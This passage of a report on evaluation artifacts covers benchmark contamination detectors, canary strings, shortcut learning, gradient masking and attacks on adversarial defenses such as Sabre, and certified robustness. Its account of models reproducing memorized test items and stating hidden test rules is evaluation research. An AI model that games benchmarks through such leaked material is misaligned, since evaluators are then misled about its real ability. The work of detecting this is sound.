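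An explanation method might therefore have highlighted the photographer's tag on the horse pictures in any model. The experiment with the tagged car is better evidence for that shortcut. Clark and colleagues tested a limited set of methods on images of cats, dogs, animals and vehicles, so their result doesn't necessarily hold for text. However, both studies tested Integrated Gradients, and its 0.71 on planted words might partly reflect how odd those words are.

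### Marker strings in benchmarks

Some benchmark designers plant a marker in their own files to make contamination easier to prevent or detect. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022, contains a unique string of random-looking characters, often called a canary string. Developers were supposed to remove any document containing it from their training data. Other benchmarks adopted the idea, and many of them include the BIG-bench string.

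A model that can reproduce the string has almost certainly trained on text that contained it, because the chance of guessing its 32 random hexadecimal digits is 16⁻³², or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro among the models that have reproduced the string.

Reproducing the string doesn't prove that those models trained on test questions, because the string also appears in blog posts and discussions about benchmarks. A model that can't reproduce it may still have trained on test questions, if it saw the string too rarely to memorize it or saw copies of the questions without it.

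The post confirms that Google chooses not to filter by the string and criticizes the company for it. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google filters out text containing the benchmark questions, which also catches copies that lack the string. This is a reasonable defense, and both sides agree that a developer could use both filters. But when a developer doesn't filter by the string, a model's ability to recite it is weaker evidence that benchmark questions got into the training data.

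### Detectors facing known contamination

To test methods for detecting contamination, researchers need models whose training data they know. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) compared five methods on cases with known answers and found that the methods often disagreed. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) reviewed 50 papers and found that some of the methods' assumptions were wrong in its case studies.

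Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three newer methods on 25 models. They used records of the models' training data, so the contamination was real instead of planted. LLM Dataset Inference compares a model's behavior on the suspect texts with its behavior on similar texts it wasn't trained on. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does the same with artificial comparison texts. CoDeC gives the model another item from the same dataset and checks whether its confidence falls, which would suggest that it had already been trained on the dataset.

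In the first experiment, they took 2,000 documents at a time from the training and test portions of four text collections, and checked four sizes of Pythia model. This gave 16 cases where the model had trained on the texts and 16 where it hadn't:

| Method | Trained-on texts flagged | Unseen texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 12 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
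| CoDeC | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

CoDeC found all the contamination only because it flagged everything. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), which introduced CoDeC, had reported an AUC of 99.9% for separating datasets used in training from unseen ones. Zarzecki and colleagues also found higher scores for training collections than for unrelated benchmarks. But the method failed to distinguish two parts of the same collection, which an auditor needs to do if a developer is allowed to train on one part and test on the other.

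LLM Dataset Inference did best here but was less reliable elsewhere. It missed the medical exam questions that all seven medical models had trained on. It also wrongly flagged the training portions of two benchmarks for all three OLMo 2 models, possibly because those portions differ in difficulty or style from the test portions used for comparison. Across all the experiments, 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. That percentage reflects false alarms and inconclusive results as well as missed contamination, so it isn't the share of contamination that the methods found.

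In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also contaminated models deliberately. When contamination was the last step in training, most of the ten detectors they tested did little better than random guessing.

### How much contamination could an audit have found?

When a detector finds nothing, either the benchmark is clean or the detector is too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to use items of known status to tell how weak it is. They first calculate the detector's efficacy *e*, which is the difference between its average scores for seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation for unseen items. The smallest contaminated share that an audit of *m* items can reliably detect is then roughly

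$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

Here "reliably" means finding contamination 80% of the time while wrongly flagging a clean benchmark 5% of the time. With 1,000 items and an efficacy of 1, the audit could reliably detect contamination of about 8% of the benchmark. With an efficacy of 0.25, about 31% of the items would have to be contaminated, so the audit could find nothing even if a quarter of them were.

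The formula is only a rough guide. Shihab and colleagues used it to choose how many items to test in nine settings with adequate controls, and the audits detected contamination between 1% and 74% of the time instead of the intended 80%. Simulating the whole audit on items of known status worked better.

They also planted contamination in several forms. They trained a small Pythia model on 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, with four copies of each, and held back another 200. For comparison, they gave a second copy of the model the same extra training without the questions. The difference in signal between the two models, averaged over five runs, depended on what they had planted:

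| Planted material | Signal beyond the clean model |
|---|---|
| Exact questions and answers | 1.01 |
| Paraphrases | 0.70 |
| Questions and answers with the words shuffled | 0.44 |
| Answers only | −0.01 |

The answers alone seemed to produce a weak signal of 0.19, but the clean model produced the same signal. Without that comparison, the researchers would have wrongly credited the detector with a finding. The experiment used a very small model, and the amount of planted text differed between conditions, so the order of the first three rows is more informative than the gaps between them.

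### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

An advantage of the binarization test over the other methods is that the evaluator plants the flaw in the defended model itself and changes only its last layer. Researchers usually have to retrain a model to plant a shortcut or contamination. Outsiders can't retrain a closed commercial model, so they have to test the detector on another model and assume that it works equally well on the closed one.

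Planted shortcuts and contamination also tend to be easier to find than natural ones. Nonsense words are conspicuous, and four exact copies of a question leave a stronger trace than a paraphrase on a web page. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a detector based on a model's internal activity that had an AUC of only 0.54 for items the model had seen once and 0.52 for items it had seen twice. A detector that misses easy planted flaws is unlikely to find subtler ones, but finding the easy ones doesn't guarantee that it will.

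*When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a small experiment outside benchmarking with a similar result. Language models searched documents for planted errors and found 9 of 12 absurd insertions but only 6 of 12 statements whose meaning had been reversed. The difference could easily be due to chance, and many of the absurd insertions used the same phrase, "dolphin choir".

Experiments on how contamination affects scores have a similar limitation. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) notes that earlier experiments mostly used classification or multiple-choice tests, while current benchmarks increasingly require models to write out an answer. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) compares past studies on whether they covered reworded duplicates and whether they used realistic training data. One of the early experiments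 it lists used models with only 100 to 300 million parameters.

Planting versions of a flaw that range from obvious to subtle would show where a detector stops working. *Excess Separability* recommends publishing this limit along with any negative result. It also suggests that benchmark designers hold back a random selection of items from release. Auditors could then compare a model's behavior on the public items with its behavior on items from the same source that it can't have seen. This would prevent the false alarms that Zarzecki and colleagues found when the two sets differed in style. But the widely used benchmarks ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU have no held-back items of this kind.

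## Which safeguards work for one artifact and fail for the other?

Benchmark designers can help auditors by holding back some test items, though this works only while the items stay secret. Secrecy is one of the simplest protections against leakage, but it makes gradient masking harder to discover. Most other safeguards also work against only some artifacts.

### What to hide and what to publish

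A model can't have trained on questions its developer never had. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, keeps its test set private and releases only a few sample items, on the grounds that evaluators can sometimes detect contamination afterward but can't undo it. Kapoor and Narayanan note that prediction competitions work the same way, with an outside organizer keeping the test data. In most scientific research, the person building the model has the whole dataset, and many leaks happen because of this.

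Keeping a test set secret has drawbacks. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, object that outsiders can't verify results on a private benchmark and that its owners may give only some companies access. According to Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, a hidden test set may also leak through break-ins or repeated use, since every score reveals a little about the answers.

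Evaluators of commercial models also have to send the questions to the company that runs the model, which creates a risk of leaks. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, accepted this risk for their private set of math problems, but kept a few extra problems out of the test in case the rest leaked. They promised to publish everything by June 2025 so that others could check their work.

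Hiding tests from a model only while it works is not enough. Terminal-Bench grades AI agents with tests that they can't see. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared to state rules from these tests, without having been told them, on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor. On a task that asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, the model listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. However, it could have learned these from harmony textbooks, which give standard ranges for the four voices. The counts are also uncertain because they come from an automatic judge.

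Secrecy has the opposite effect for a defense against adversarial examples. To repair a masked gradient, an evaluator has to know which component breaks it. If the designers hide that component, evaluators have to use weaker attacks, and a false claim of robustness can go undetected for longer. The denoiser described earlier resisted attacks from outsiders but not from evaluators with full access.

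The two policies are compatible because an evaluator can keep the test images private while the designers publish the defense.

### New test items

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models had memorized GSM8k, a public benchmark of grade-school math. They used GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems that human writers produced in the same style. Some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k, and models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's questions tended to have larger drops. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

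A lower score on a new test is evidence of contamination only if the new test is equally hard, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether their new problems were as hard as the old ones from GSM8k. People trying to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.83% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

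Balunovic and colleagues don't need to write matching problems because they test models on mathematics competition problems as soon as the organizers release them. They found strong signs that leading models had trained on problems from AIME 2024, an American high-school competition. But these models also did well on new competitions, so contamination didn't account for all of their apparent ability.

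Another approach is to disguise the old items. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, changed the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified without changing how the code behaves. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions ("QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite"), reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug. The success rates of the four models they tested fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming caused the largest drop.

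To check whether disguised code is simply harder to work with, Chen and colleagues made the same changes to tasks newer than the models. The success rate on those tasks held steady, although the models needed more steps. This suggests that the drop on the old tasks came largely from losing familiar cues. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found similar drops, of 13.3 and 15.8 points, after repeating a test with modified programming tasks. Those modifications changed what the agent had to do, so some of the drop may reflect harder tasks.

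New items do nothing about gradient masking, because the obstacle is in the model and the same attack will run into it again.

### Data from another source

New items from the same source don't usually expose shortcuts either. Data from another source can, as with the hospital X-rays, but only if the shortcut fails there.

Haroon's two collections of Urdu news were a good pair because fake articles were much longer than real ones in only one of them. He also compared two English collections, WELFake and ISOT, which are less independent. ISOT takes its real news from Reuters, which is also one of WELFake's four sources. A model that learned to treat Reuters style as a sign of real news could use the same rule on both. Haroon checked that no article appeared in both collections, but that doesn't remove a shared style. Fake articles are also longer on average in both collections, by 31% in WELFake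 and 9% in ISOT.

A good score on outside data is therefore only as convincing as the evidence that the two sources differ in the suspected clue. Researchers can measure an obvious clue such as length in both sources, but they can't measure one that nobody has thought of.

For masking, an outside source is no better than any other new data.

### Records of data and records of attacks

Splitting data correctly and removing duplicates prevents leaks before evaluation. Researchers have to do this thoroughly, because a little contamination can have a large effect. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* estimates that one copy of the MATH test set in the training data let models reach a lower loss than any amount of training on clean data would have. The models had at most 344 million parameters, so the effect may be larger or smaller in bigger models.

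To show readers that they have prevented leaks, researchers can fill out a model info sheet. Kapoor and Narayanan designed this form to require three arguments:

- why the test data did not interact with the training data at any stage;
- why every input is legitimate for the claim;
- why the test set comes from the population that the claim is about.

Kapoor and Narayanan say that most scientific papers using machine learning give none of the arguments against leakage that their model info sheets require, and that the sheets would have exposed the leaks in the four civil-war papers. They acknowledge that nobody can verify a sheet without the code and data, that a false answer may reassure reviewers, and that people without enough expertise may miss a subtle leak.

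A perfect info sheet reveals nothing about gradient masking, because it describes the data and not the attack. Judging by the failures described earlier, an equivalent record of an attack would have to contain:

- the perturbation budget and what the attacker knows;
- the exact model, including all preprocessing and settings, since one evaluation failed because the model's internal statistics kept changing during the attack;
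- every component that is random or has no usable derivative, and how the attack dealt with it;
- the loss, the number and size of the steps, the restarts and the label given to the attack, since using the predicted label can turn wrong answers into right ones;
- the loss after each step and the altered images, so that others can see whether the attack stalled or discarded a success;
- the results of checks with known answers, such as an unlimited budget or a planted adversarial example;
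- all the attacks tried, including the unsuccessful ones, and the reasons for expecting them to work on this defense.

Even a complete attack record would prove less than an info sheet. An accurate info sheet that covers every stage can show that the test data stayed separate. An attack record can show that the search for adversarial examples was competent, but not that it found them all.

### A perfect attack on a leaked test set

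A stronger attack repairs a masked evaluation, but it can't clean a test set. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 test images were also in the training data. The model's true robust accuracy is 50% on those images and 30% on new ones. An attack that always finds the worst alteration would then measure

$$0.3 \times 50\% + 0.7 \times 30\% = 36\%$$

although users with new images would get 30%. The attack has done its job perfectly, since 36% is the right answer for these 1,000 images. The numbers are invented, but the same would be true of any test set on which the model does better than it would on new images.

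### Guarantees instead of attacks

A certified bound is a mathematical proof that no alteration within the budget changes the model's answer. The share of test images that have both a correct answer and such a proof is a lower bound on the model's robust accuracy on the test set, and its accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

Randomized smoothing provides such proofs for large networks. The classifier labels many copies of an image with random noise added, and the final answer is the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* the probability of the most common label. If *p* is above one half, the answer stays the same for every alteration δ with

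$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Moving the image a short distance moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the most common label can't lose its majority. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.84, the guaranteed distance is about 0.5.

The proof doesn't use gradients, so masking can't affect it. Evaluators have to estimate *p* by sampling, but because *p* is an average over the noise, ordinary statistics gives a reliable lower limit for it.

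The guarantees are still modest. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at a distance of 0.5 in 2019, and Nicholas Carlini and others raised this to 71% in 2022. A change of that distance, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an image, alters each number by 0.0013, about a third of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. An attack that can change each number by up to 8/255 can move the image a distance of about 12.

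Other proofs limit how fast the model's output can change. Let *g* be the lead of the correct class over another class in the model's raw scores. If the lead can shrink by at most *L* per unit of distance anywhere near the image, then the other class can't overtake it within a distance of

$$\frac{g}{L}$$

*L* is called the local Lipschitz constant. A proof needs an upper bound on *L*, but such bounds are often far too high, which makes the guaranteed distance very small. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) reported what were then the largest known guarantees of this kind for two large image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16.

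Certified accuracy is also an average over test images. If those images leaked into training, it will overestimate certified accuracy on new images, as in the example with the perfect attack.

### Can a score replace the attack?

The CLEVER robustness score estimates *L* instead of proving a limit on it. It computes the gradient at many random points near the image, then uses extreme value theory to estimate the steepest slope there from the largest gradients found. Because CLEVER doesn't run an attack, its designers hoped the score wouldn't depend on any attack's quality.

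In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow shows how to defeat CLEVER with a staircase function. The function rounds each number in the image up to the nearest of 255 levels before the image reaches an ordinary, vulnerable network. This hardly changes the image, but it makes the slope of the network's output zero at almost every point. CLEVER therefore measures a slope of zero everywhere and rates the network as extremely robust.

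CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp. Suppose the input is a single number and the ramps take up one-millionth of its range. A thousand random samples then have about a 0.1% chance of hitting a ramp, where the slope is about a million times that of a straight line with the same total rise over the range. Making the ramps narrower raises the true *L* and makes CLEVER's samples less likely to hit one.

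Goodfellow adds that rounding inside a computer can unintentionally have the same effect, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. He concludes that an estimate of a bound should not be treated as a bound.

CLEVER's designers, Weng, Zhang and colleagues, replied in the same year with *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They argued that CLEVER avoids some masking because it uses raw scores instead of probabilities and samples points away from the image itself. For staircases, they borrowed the repair by Athalye and colleagues, which ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. They tested this on an ImageNet network with two defenses that mask gradients. For the class closest to overtaking the correct one, the average CLEVER score was 0.142 without a defense, 0.102 with rounding and 0.115 with JPEG compression. Masking therefore did not raise the repaired score, and Weng and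 colleagues concluded that they had remedied Goodfellow's concerns.

Weng and colleagues fixed only some of the problems Goodfellow raised. Their repair works when the evaluator knows which component masks the gradient, and Goodfellow had already said that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates in that case. It doesn't help an evaluator who is unaware of the masking, and their reply includes no way to detect it. Weng and colleagues also say that Goodfellow's concern is about attackers who estimate gradients from small changes in the output, while CLEVER computes gradients directly. But computing gradients directly doesn't solve the problem, because the exact gradient of a staircase function is also zero almost everywhere.

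Later comparisons found that CLEVER can be wrong even on undefended networks. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) calculated *L* exactly for very small networks. CLEVER's estimate was 37% too low on average for networks that read digits, which would make the supposedly safe distance about 59% too large. On artificial data it was 28% too high. The methods with guarantees were often less accurate, but their errors were always overestimates of *L*, which make the safe distance too small rather than too large.

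In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022), CLEVER did much better, with an average error of about −1%. However, it once estimated *L* at about 127 for a network where its other estimates during training were all below 4, and a method with guaranteed results showed that the 127 was wrong.

Little disagreement remains about what the CLEVER score is. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), which four of CLEVER's designers co-wrote, calls it a good estimate of the smallest harmful change, "albeit without providing certificates". An evaluator who uses CLEVER still has to look for gradient masking and fix it, as with an attack.

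### Could leakage have a certificate?

If the test items are new and come from the right population, an ordinary confidence interval provides a statistical guarantee. Talwar asks what an evaluator can still establish if the model may have trained on the test items. A model that is right about everything and one that has memorized the test answers but is wrong about everything else would give identical answers on the test, so no analysis of those answers can tell them apart.

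Talwar proves that an accurate evaluation is possible in this situation only if a fairly small number of distinct inputs makes up nearly all of what users will ask. Memorized answers are then not a problem, because users will ask the same questions. For example, a transit company's chatbot should know the price of a monthly pass, even if the question and answer are widely available online. Talwar's evaluator uses one sample to record the model's answers and a second to score them. Any input that appears only in the second sample gets the worst possible score, which barely affects the result if such inputs are rare.

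Many tasks don't meet this condition, and for those the evaluator needs more information. New inputs without answers are sometimes enough. If the right answers follow a linear rule, for instance, the answer for *x* must equal the answer for *x* + *r* minus the answer for *r*, for any *r*. An evaluator can check this for random values of *r* without knowing any correct answer. But few real tasks have such a rule.

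A limit on the amount of leakage would also help. If a model answers *C* of *n* questions correctly and at most *k* questions leaked, then it answered at least *C* − *k* questions without having seen them, so

$$\text{share answered correctly without a leak} \ge \frac{C-k}{n}$$

In the earlier example with 79% measured accuracy and 30% duplicates, this gives 49%, well below the true 70%. The result is safe but pessimistic, like a certified bound on robustness, but unlike that bound it depends on a fact about the training data that outsiders usually can't check.

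*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses the number of leaks it detects in place of *k*. It let four language models keep writing after they had answered a test question, and counted another test question as leaked if a model wrote it out in full with the reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, in this way, including the misspelling "examble". When the study marked all leaked questions wrong, this model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last of the four.

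The adjusted score is too low when it penalizes the model for questions it could have solved anyway, as the score of 3.66% on HumanEval suggests. It can also be too high, because the search finds only nearly exact copies and misses paraphrases. A better search could find more leaks and lower the score further, much as a better attack lowers measured robust accuracy.

### Repeated runs and confidence intervals

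Researchers often repeat an experiment with different random settings and report the average and its uncertainty. This is good practice, but it doesn't reveal leakage or shortcuts, because training records in the test set or a shortcut in the data will be present in every run. Kapoor and Narayanan found that 9 of the 12 civil-war papers neither tested whether differences between models were significant nor reported their uncertainty, but they treat this as a separate problem from leakage.

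Gradient masking can make repeated results look especially reliable. An attack that starts from the original image and finds a zero gradient will fail the same way every time, so the measured variation is zero.

Repeating an attack helps if each run starts from a different random point and the evaluator keeps the worst result for each image, because the extra runs search more of the possible perturbations. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of fooling a model on each image in each run. The average robust accuracy over five runs is about 80%, however many images the evaluator uses. If the evaluator instead counts an image as robust only if it survives all five runs, the figure is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

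The table assumes that the evaluator applies each safeguard properly:

| Safeguard | Leakage | Shortcuts | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the test set secret | Limits contamination while the secret lasts | No help if the hidden items contain the same clue | No help |
| Publishing the model and defense | Helps audits, but doesn't clean the test set | Helps researchers look for clues | Makes adaptive attacks possible |
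| New items from the same source | Expose contamination if equally hard | Usually no help | No help |
| Data from another source | Can expose leaks that depend on the original data | Exposes clues that the sources don't share | No help |
| Correct splitting and removal of duplicates | Prevents many leaks | No help | No help |
| Model info sheet | Documents separation and legitimate inputs | Can reveal a mismatch between test and task | No help without a record of the attack |
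| Stronger attack | Doesn't clean the test set | Can expose reliance on fragile features | Lowers the false score |
| Certified bound | Inherits the flaws of the test set | Inherits the flaws of the test set | Guarantees a minimum on the tested images |
| CLEVER score | No help | No help | Masking can inflate it too |
| Repeated runs and confidence intervals | Leave the error in place | Leave the error in place | Help only if the evaluator keeps the worst result for each image |

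## How much do checklists and habits of suspicion catch in practice?

Most safeguards help only if someone doubts a result enough to use them. Researchers who study adversarial examples and those who study leakage have different habits of suspicion, and re-examinations of published work show which errors these habits have caught and missed.

### Two habits of doubt

In their 2019 guide, the source of several checks described earlier, Carlini and colleagues ask designers who have put a lot of effort into a defense to "completely switch their frame of mind" and try as hard as they can to break it. By then, designers easily come to believe that the defense works, especially if the standard attacks fail, but attacks often fail only because someone ran them incorrectly.

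Designers of a defense should ask which attacks could defeat it, assuming an attacker who knows how it works, and show that each one fails. They should also run these attacks on the same model with the defense removed. If an attack fails there too, the problem is probably with the attack.

Researchers who study leakage also look for another explanation of a good score, but they usually start by asking how the model could have known the answer. They look for information the model could use without doing the intended reasoning, then test how well that information predicts the answer on its own, for instance with a partial-input baseline.

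### A defense with impossible numbers

Sabre is a defense that filters an image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the paper on Sabre in 2024. The designers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time at a budget of 8/255, compared with 29% for the best earlier defense.

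Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, points out two impossible results in the Sabre paper. Sabre's accuracy was about 93% at a perturbation budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image into a gray square. On a set of speech commands, its accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under a 20-step attack.

Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist, a screenshot of the paper and a passage or figure to focus on, rather than explaining these problems himself. The model identified both problems, and Carlini confirmed its answers. Sabre's designers objected that language models often get facts wrong and should not judge research. Carlini had also told the model where to look, so this shows only that the checklist covers such flaws, not that a model would find them unaided.

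The designers also defended the numbers, writing that Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise, so an attacked recording can come out cleaner than an untouched one. This may explain why the model did better under attack, but an attacker can also submit the untouched recording, so robust accuracy was at most 83.57%. The designers accepted the theory behind the gray squares but replied that an attack might not find such alterations. In doing so they conceded the criticism, because an attack that misses alterations known to exist can't measure robustness.

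The cause was visible only in the code. Sabre's filter had a usable gradient, but the evaluation replaced it with the backward-pass substitute that Athalye and colleagues had invented for defenses without one. A tool for repairing masked gradients had therefore masked a good gradient. Carlini removed the substitute by changing one line. The designers then revised their code three times, and he broke each version with another small change:

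| Version of the code | Why the attack failed | Carlini's change | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | An unnecessary substitute hid the useful gradient | Remove the substitute | 0% |
| First revision | The gradient of a new rounding step pointed the wrong way | Add a substitute for the rounding step | 0%, on a model that Carlini trained |
| Second revision | Another rounding step made the gradient zero | Skip the rounding during the attack | 0% |
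| Third revision | Following the gradient raised accuracy, for unknown reasons | Step in the opposite direction | 4% |

The designers had tried to give the rounding step in the first revision a usable gradient. If *u* is a pixel value multiplied by 10, their function works out to

$$r(u) = \lfloor u \rfloor - c\,u + s$$

where ⌊*u*⌋ is *u* rounded down, *c* is a small constant, and *s* is 1 if the value should round up and 0 otherwise. Between jumps, only the middle term changes, so the slope is −*c*. A rounded value should rise with the original, but this slope is negative, so it sends the attack away from the adversarial examples.

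The paper's text could also mislead a careful reader. It describes Sabre as "virtually as robust against adaptive attacks as it is against weak attacks". The designers later explained that by "adaptive" they meant choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input. They had not designed an attack specifically for Sabre, and considered doing so outside the paper's scope.

The conference accepted the paper when the checklist had been public for five years, and the checklist covers both impossible results. The reviewers either didn't apply it or didn't act on what they found.

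### Adaptive attacks that still fell short

Designers can also follow the advice and still overestimate their defense. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined 13 recent defenses, almost all of which had passed such a test, and defeated every one. In most cases their attacks reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model, so the defense added no robustness.

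A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because papers on attacks usually show only the attack that worked. They therefore describe their whole process, starting with their first guesses from reading each defense's paper and code.

Some designers had also used attacks whose loss function could be high for images that the model still classified correctly. Even if such an attack found the image with the highest loss, that image might not be an adversarial example. Checking for zero or noisy gradients would not reveal this problem, because the gradient correctly points toward higher loss.

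The attacks that broke the 13 defenses used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. But no single attack would have worked on every defense, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A checklist can remind designers to run an adaptive attack, but they still have to work out which one.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defenses from papers at three leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, so they are not a random sample. However, they made the selection before knowing the results and reported every case. They also note that some of the techniques might still improve robustness in another form. The designers of 12 defenses acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the designers of the other did not reply.

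### What thirty security papers contained

The review by Arp and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often leakage and related problems get past peer review. They chose 30 papers that used machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware, all published at the four leading security conferences over ten years. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. In doubtful cases they decided in the authors' favor.

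The reviewers found sampling bias in 90% of the papers, data snooping in 73% and an inappropriate threat model in more than half. These figures include papers whose authors had partly dealt with the problem. The papers discussed only 22% of the problems the reviewers found. Sometimes the reviewers couldn't tell whether a paper had a problem, for instance because it didn't explain how its authors had split or normalized the data. Kapoor and Narayanan had the same difficulty with the civil-war forecasts, since they couldn't have found any of the errors by reading the papers.

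Arp and colleagues also asked 135 of the papers' authors for their views, and 49 replied, representing 13 of the papers. On average, the respondents agreed with 63% of the findings. All of them accepted that their paper might have at least one of the ten pitfalls. They counted an average of 2.77 in their own work, while the reviewers had found at least three in every paper. Forty-four percent neither agreed nor disagreed that data snooping is easy to avoid.

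The authors may have agreed less readily than the designers of the broken defenses because many of these pitfalls are matters of judgment. To find out how much the pitfalls matter, Arp and colleagues ran experiments in four areas:

| Task | What looked suspicious | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting malicious Android apps | Harmless apps tend to come from Google's store, and malicious ones from Chinese stores | With all apps from Google's store, one detector found 84.6% of the malicious ones instead of 96.4% |
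| Identifying programmers from their code | Most contestants pasted their own template into every file | Accuracy fell by 48% without the unused code in the test files |
| Finding security flaws in code | Some memory sizes occurred almost only in safe code | A simple model found 96.3% of the flaws, and a neural network with 18 times as many parameters found 81.8% |
| Detecting an attack on a network | All harmless traffic seemed to stop when the attack began | Counting packets detected 99.6% of the attack traffic, and a complex neural system 88.2% |

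Accuracy would have been a poor warning sign in the first case, because it fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. There were ten harmless apps for every malicious one, so a detector could miss many malicious apps and still be right most of the time. The last two results show that the test data was too easy to justify such complex models, but they don't prove that the neural networks are useless.

### Two audits from September 2026

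Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined ISOT, one of the English fake-news collections that Haroon compared. Many papers report accuracy above 98% on ISOT. Verma found this suspicious because judging whether a claim is true generally requires evidence from outside the text. Simple word counts also scored about as well as large language models, which suggested that the task had an easy solution.

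He found three leaks:

- Real and fake articles have no subject labels in common, so a model that sees only the label gets a perfect F1 score of 1.000.
- The name of the news agency Reuters appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.
- With an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appear in the training set.

Removing all three lowered F1 only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. All the real articles came from one agency, and its style appears throughout their text. Even after Verma deleted the 1,000 words that mattered most to the model, F1 was still 0.926. A researcher who fixed only the three leaks and tested again would probably have concluded that the original score was sound.

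To find out whether the models had learned anything about truth, he tested them on LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked claims. Their AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. The claims in LIAR are much shorter than news articles, which may account for some of the drop. Testing on new topics within ISOT avoids that problem. A fine-tuned language model's score fell from 0.9993 to 0.689 in that test, with the balance of real and fake articles held constant. The simple model's score fell only from 0.9905 to 0.9427, so the more capable model seems to have relied more heavily on the shortcut.

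The other audit tested a revised version of TruthfulQA. The benchmark's designers had introduced this version, with two answers per question, after others showed that test-taking tricks worked on the multiple-choice version. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined whether the right and wrong answers in the new version still differed in form. They described each answer by six features, such as its length and the number of negative words, and trained a simple classifier on them. Without seeing the questions, the classifier identified right and wrong answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

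Namjoo and colleagues also checked 13 other benchmarks. The worst was the question-answering part of HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting made-up answers, where the same six features gave an AUC of 0.973. The made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Another benchmark, HaluBench, has the same problem because 10,000 of its 14,900 items were copied from this set.

To clean TruthfulQA, they gave each pair of answers a score for how strongly it reinforces the overall pattern:

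$$b_i = \sum_{f} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta_{i,f}|\,A_{i,f}$$

Here $\beta_f$ is the classifier's weight for feature *f*, and $\Delta_{i,f}$ is the difference between the right and wrong answers in pair *i*. $A_{i,f}$ is 1 if the difference goes in the same direction as in the whole benchmark, and 0 otherwise. They repeatedly removed the pair with the highest score and retrained the classifier until its AUC was at most 0.53. They then restored any pairs that didn't push the AUC back above 0.53, which left 476 of the 790 pairs.

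The cleaning removed only the clues that these six features measure. Namjoo and colleagues cite a study in which a language model trained on the answer options alone reached 83% on the uncleaned version. Some of the gap between 68.9% and 83% may come from knowledge about the world, and some may come from other clues in the wording.

### Which clues work for both kinds of artifact?

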